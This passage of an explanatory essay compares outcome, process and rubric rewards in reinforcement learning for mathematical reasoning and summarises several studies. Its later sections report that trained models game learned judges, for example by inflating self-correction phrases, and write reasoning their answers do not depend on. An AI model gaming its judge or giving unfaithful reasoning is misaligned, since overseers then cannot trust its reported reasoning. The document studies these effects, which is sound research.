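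Suppose the model samples both of these, along with two solutions that have wrong answers and receive no reward. An outcome-only reward is 1 for a right answer. A process-aware reward is 1 only if the derivation is also sound. A simple rubric gives 1/3 for each of three steps (multiplying the equations, expanding the product and isolating the answer), and the lucky solution completes only the first.

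| Reward scheme | Sound solution: reward | Sound solution: advantage | Lucky solution: reward | Lucky solution: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Process-aware | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Rubric | 1 | +1.63 | ⅓ | 0 |

The outcome reward reinforces both solutions equally, while the process-aware reward discourages the lucky one. Under the rubric, the lucky solution scores exactly the group's average, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

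An outcome reward also treats every step of a solution alike. Xie and colleagues checked the steps in about 1,000 solutions by a small model, Qwen3-8B. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have earned a reward. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were right but would have been penalised.

### Evidence that process rewards help

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for each right answer and the other with scores from their rubric-based judge. Each copy then attempted every AIME 2024 problem 1,024 times. The rubric-trained copy produced at least one right answer with sound reasoning on 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other copy. The rubric also helped with answers regardless of reasoning, as the rubric-trained copy got at least one right answer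 on about 84% of the problems, compared with about 58% for the other.

Across Mang and colleagues' tests, unexplained jumps to the answer fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to the model writing more detailed derivations.

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded whether the reasoning was sound, but it had also written the rubrics and supplied the marks used to train the rubric-based judge. The rubric-trained model could therefore have learned to write solutions that Gemini would mark as sound. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with people's and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But with 1,024 attempts, a single wrong approval is enough to count a problem as solved. If Gemini had an independent 3% chance of approving each unsound solution, it would have a 78% chance of approving at least one of 50 that reached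 the right answer to a problem. Such errors may have inflated both models' success rates, though probably more for the outcome-trained model, which reasons unsoundly more often.

Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, for both rewards. In one run the judge checked only the answer, while in the other the reward also required the judge to find the derivation sound. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

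| Test | Outcome-only reward | Process-aware reward | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.85% | 37.14% | +8.29 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.61% | 30.73% | +9.12 |
| Beyond-AIME | 11.27% | 18.58% | +7.31 |
| SuperGPQA | 41.26% | 31.60% | −9.66 |
| Average of all seven tests | 43.15% | 47.07% | +3.92 |

The score on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many disciplines, fell by almost ten points, although Wang and colleagues call the improvements consistent. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, improved on all seven tests. The scores are based only on final answers, so they show that rewarding sound derivations can produce more right answers, but they don't measure how many of the derivations were sound. The judge had caught fewer than half of the lucky guesses in Wang and colleagues' benchmark of hard cases, so a judge evidently needn't be very accurate to be useful in training.

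Process rewards can also help a model keep trying different approaches. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents to analyse data. With an outcome-only reward, the model's output became much less varied, and the model stopped improving after 200 steps. With process rewards, its output stayed more varied and it kept improving.

### How a rubric can penalise a valid method

The problem about *x* and *y* has another sound solution. The first equation gives *xy* = 3*y* − 1, and eliminating *x* from the second gives 3*y*² − 12*y* + 4 = 0, so *xy* = 5 ± 2√6. These two values are reciprocals, so *xy* + 1/(*xy*) is their sum, 10. Because this solution never multiplies the two equations, a judge that applied the simple rubric literally would give it no credit, but would give the lucky solution a third of the credit.

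*Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system that writes rubrics automatically, reports this problem. Criteria added from an expert's answer often turned the expert's particular choices into requirements. The reference can also be wrong. *RubricCraft* (2026) audited 19 rubrics for spreadsheet tasks that its system had revised after comparing several models' solutions, and found errors in the reference for 11. If several different models disagree with a rubric, the evaluator should therefore recheck the reference before training on it.

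A grader can also use two rubrics. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) applies both a fixed list of expected steps and a flexible rubric that credits uncommon valid approaches, and takes the higher grade. This protects the solution by elimination, but a lucky solution needs to score well on only one of the two rubrics.

### A bonus for alternative approaches

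Xie and colleagues tried to reward unusual reasoning directly. Their method has five stages:

1. GPT-5 solves each training problem several times, and its solutions are sorted by whether the answer is right.
2. GPT-5 compares the two groups and writes a rubric of expected steps and common mistakes. If it is confident, it adds a bonus item for especially clever, efficient or elegant reasoning.
3. During training, a judge model decides which items each solution meets, and at which step.
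4. The expected steps share 0.8 points, the mistakes share a penalty of 1 point and the bonus items share 1 point.
5. The method compares each step's total with the same-numbered step in the other sampled solutions. It adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage, but only for the text of that step.

About two-thirds of the problems have a bonus item. For the problem about *x* and *y*, the bonus is for expanding the product without solving for *x* or *y* separately, which is also the method the expected steps describe. The usual solution would earn 1.8 points at the fourth stage, the lucky one about 0.27, and the solution by elimination none. The bonus here makes the rubric less fair to the alternative. The bonus in the other example that Xie and colleagues print also rewards a more compact version of the expected method.

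The method as a whole did improve results. With it, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 69.0% when the same rubrics gave one score to the whole solution and 67.3% with DAPO, an outcome-only method. On AIME 2025, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) under whole-solution scoring to 46.7% (14 of 30). However, these samples are small, and another model judged the solutions.

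The bonus's contribution is unclear. Training with only the bonus items gave an average of 70.9%, slightly below training with only the expected steps (71.4%) or only the mistakes (72.0%). Xie and colleagues did not run the full method without the bonus or count how many different solution methods the model used before and after training. They acknowledge that the rubrics may be biased against valid methods that GPT-5 rarely produces. A method that GPT-5 never produced is unlikely to have a bonus item.

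### The case for rewarding only the answer

An outcome reward needs no list of acceptable methods, so it can reinforce one that no grader would have listed. A rubric based on expert play would probably have penalised AlphaGo's move 37, but a reward for winning would not have. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) themselves point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the comparison with Go has a limit. A right answer in mathematics can rest on an invalid step, whereas a win in Go can't, because every legal move is valid.

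Wen and colleagues argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning anyway, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Let *p* be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that such a solution has the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

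When α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions are sound and 18 of those have the right answer, while 24 of the 80 unsound solutions are right by luck. The average reward is 0.42 overall, 0.9 for sound solutions and 0.3 for unsound ones. Training therefore favours sound reasoning overall, even though it also reinforces the 24 lucky solutions.

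The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one group, so a particular shortcut, such as recalling memorised answers, can still become more common if it succeeds more often than the average solution. Wen and colleagues also accept that α may not exceed β when a model's mistaken habits happen to give right answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that outcome training can fail even on very simple combinations of steps if the original model is poor, because correct steps then lead to a right answer too rarely.

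Wen and colleagues tested their argument on Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with outcome rewards. Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that untrained models catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts, and suggested that training only makes existing solution paths more likely. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they graded only the final answers. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was less clear on two easier tests, and it showed no improvement on a fifth, which has many physics problems.

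Wen and colleagues used a model with only eight billion parameters to judge the reasoning, though they had it check each solution several times and reviewed some hard cases by hand. They also found that many solutions to the easier training problems still had flawed reasoning after the model being trained was getting almost all the answers right. Guo and colleagues found something similar in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Human graders judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of the two models' 117 correct answers to competition problems. This doesn't show that the training made the reasoning worse, because Guo and colleagues didn't grade the models' reasoning before training.

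These findings are compatible with those of Mang and colleagues because Wen and colleagues compared outcome training with no such training, while Mang and colleagues compared it with rubric training. Outcome rewards can make reasoning sounder but still leave many flaws that a process reward would reduce.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model still needs the reasoning it writes. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and cut its reasoning short at different points to see how much its answer depended on the rest. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 17, a second model became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The model could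 learn many of the other tasks without writing any reasoning. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for both measures, the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed the same.

### Whether outcome rewards preserve unusual methods

An outcome reward lets a model use any method, but training may narrow that range because it tends to concentrate on whichever method already works most often. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on AIME problems, averaged over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts. It fell from 13.1% before training to 11.6% after ordinary outcome training.

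They then rewarded rare methods without listing them in advance. For each problem, the model samples eight solutions and a judge groups them by their main idea. Each solution's advantage is divided by *f*ᵃ, where *f* is the number of solutions in its group and *a* is a setting between 0 and 1. If six correct solutions use factoring and one uses a graph, then with *a* = 1 the graph solution gets six times the advantage of each factoring solution. This training raised the average success rate to 16.0%.

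Hu and colleagues also compared the model's methods with those in human solutions to 20 AIME problems. After training, the model found more of the human methods on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem it found all five known methods, up from two. The baseline was the model before any of this training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rarity bonus added to ordinary outcome training.

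The bonus goes to any rare solution with a right answer, so a lucky guess may well earn it. Checking the process before awarding the bonus would exclude some of these guesses, without requiring anyone to list the good methods.

### Choosing a reward

An outcome reward is enough when the check is sound and people need only the result. It is also the best choice for finding new methods, such as original formal proofs in Lean. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to exploit when the checker is trustworthy, whereas a learned process judge can be biased and exploited. But if every sampled solution fails, all the outcome rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, while a process reward can still give credit for partial progress.

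Using only a process reward makes sense when there is no reliable way to check the answer, as with proofs in ordinary language. But the model may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even if the reasoning is poor. When Xie and colleagues scored whole solutions with rubrics, self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per response, and many responses repeated themselves without making progress. Rewarding how reasoning looks can make the reasoning a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

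When people will rely on the derivation as well as the answer, it is better to reward both. The simplest way is to require both to be correct, as Wang and colleagues did. As in grading, the judge should have to identify a false step or a gap before it marks a solution down. Developers should then test the trained model with a different judge and have people read a sample of its solutions, including some that the training judge rejected. If the rejected solutions include sound but unfamiliar methods, the reward is discouraging those methods.
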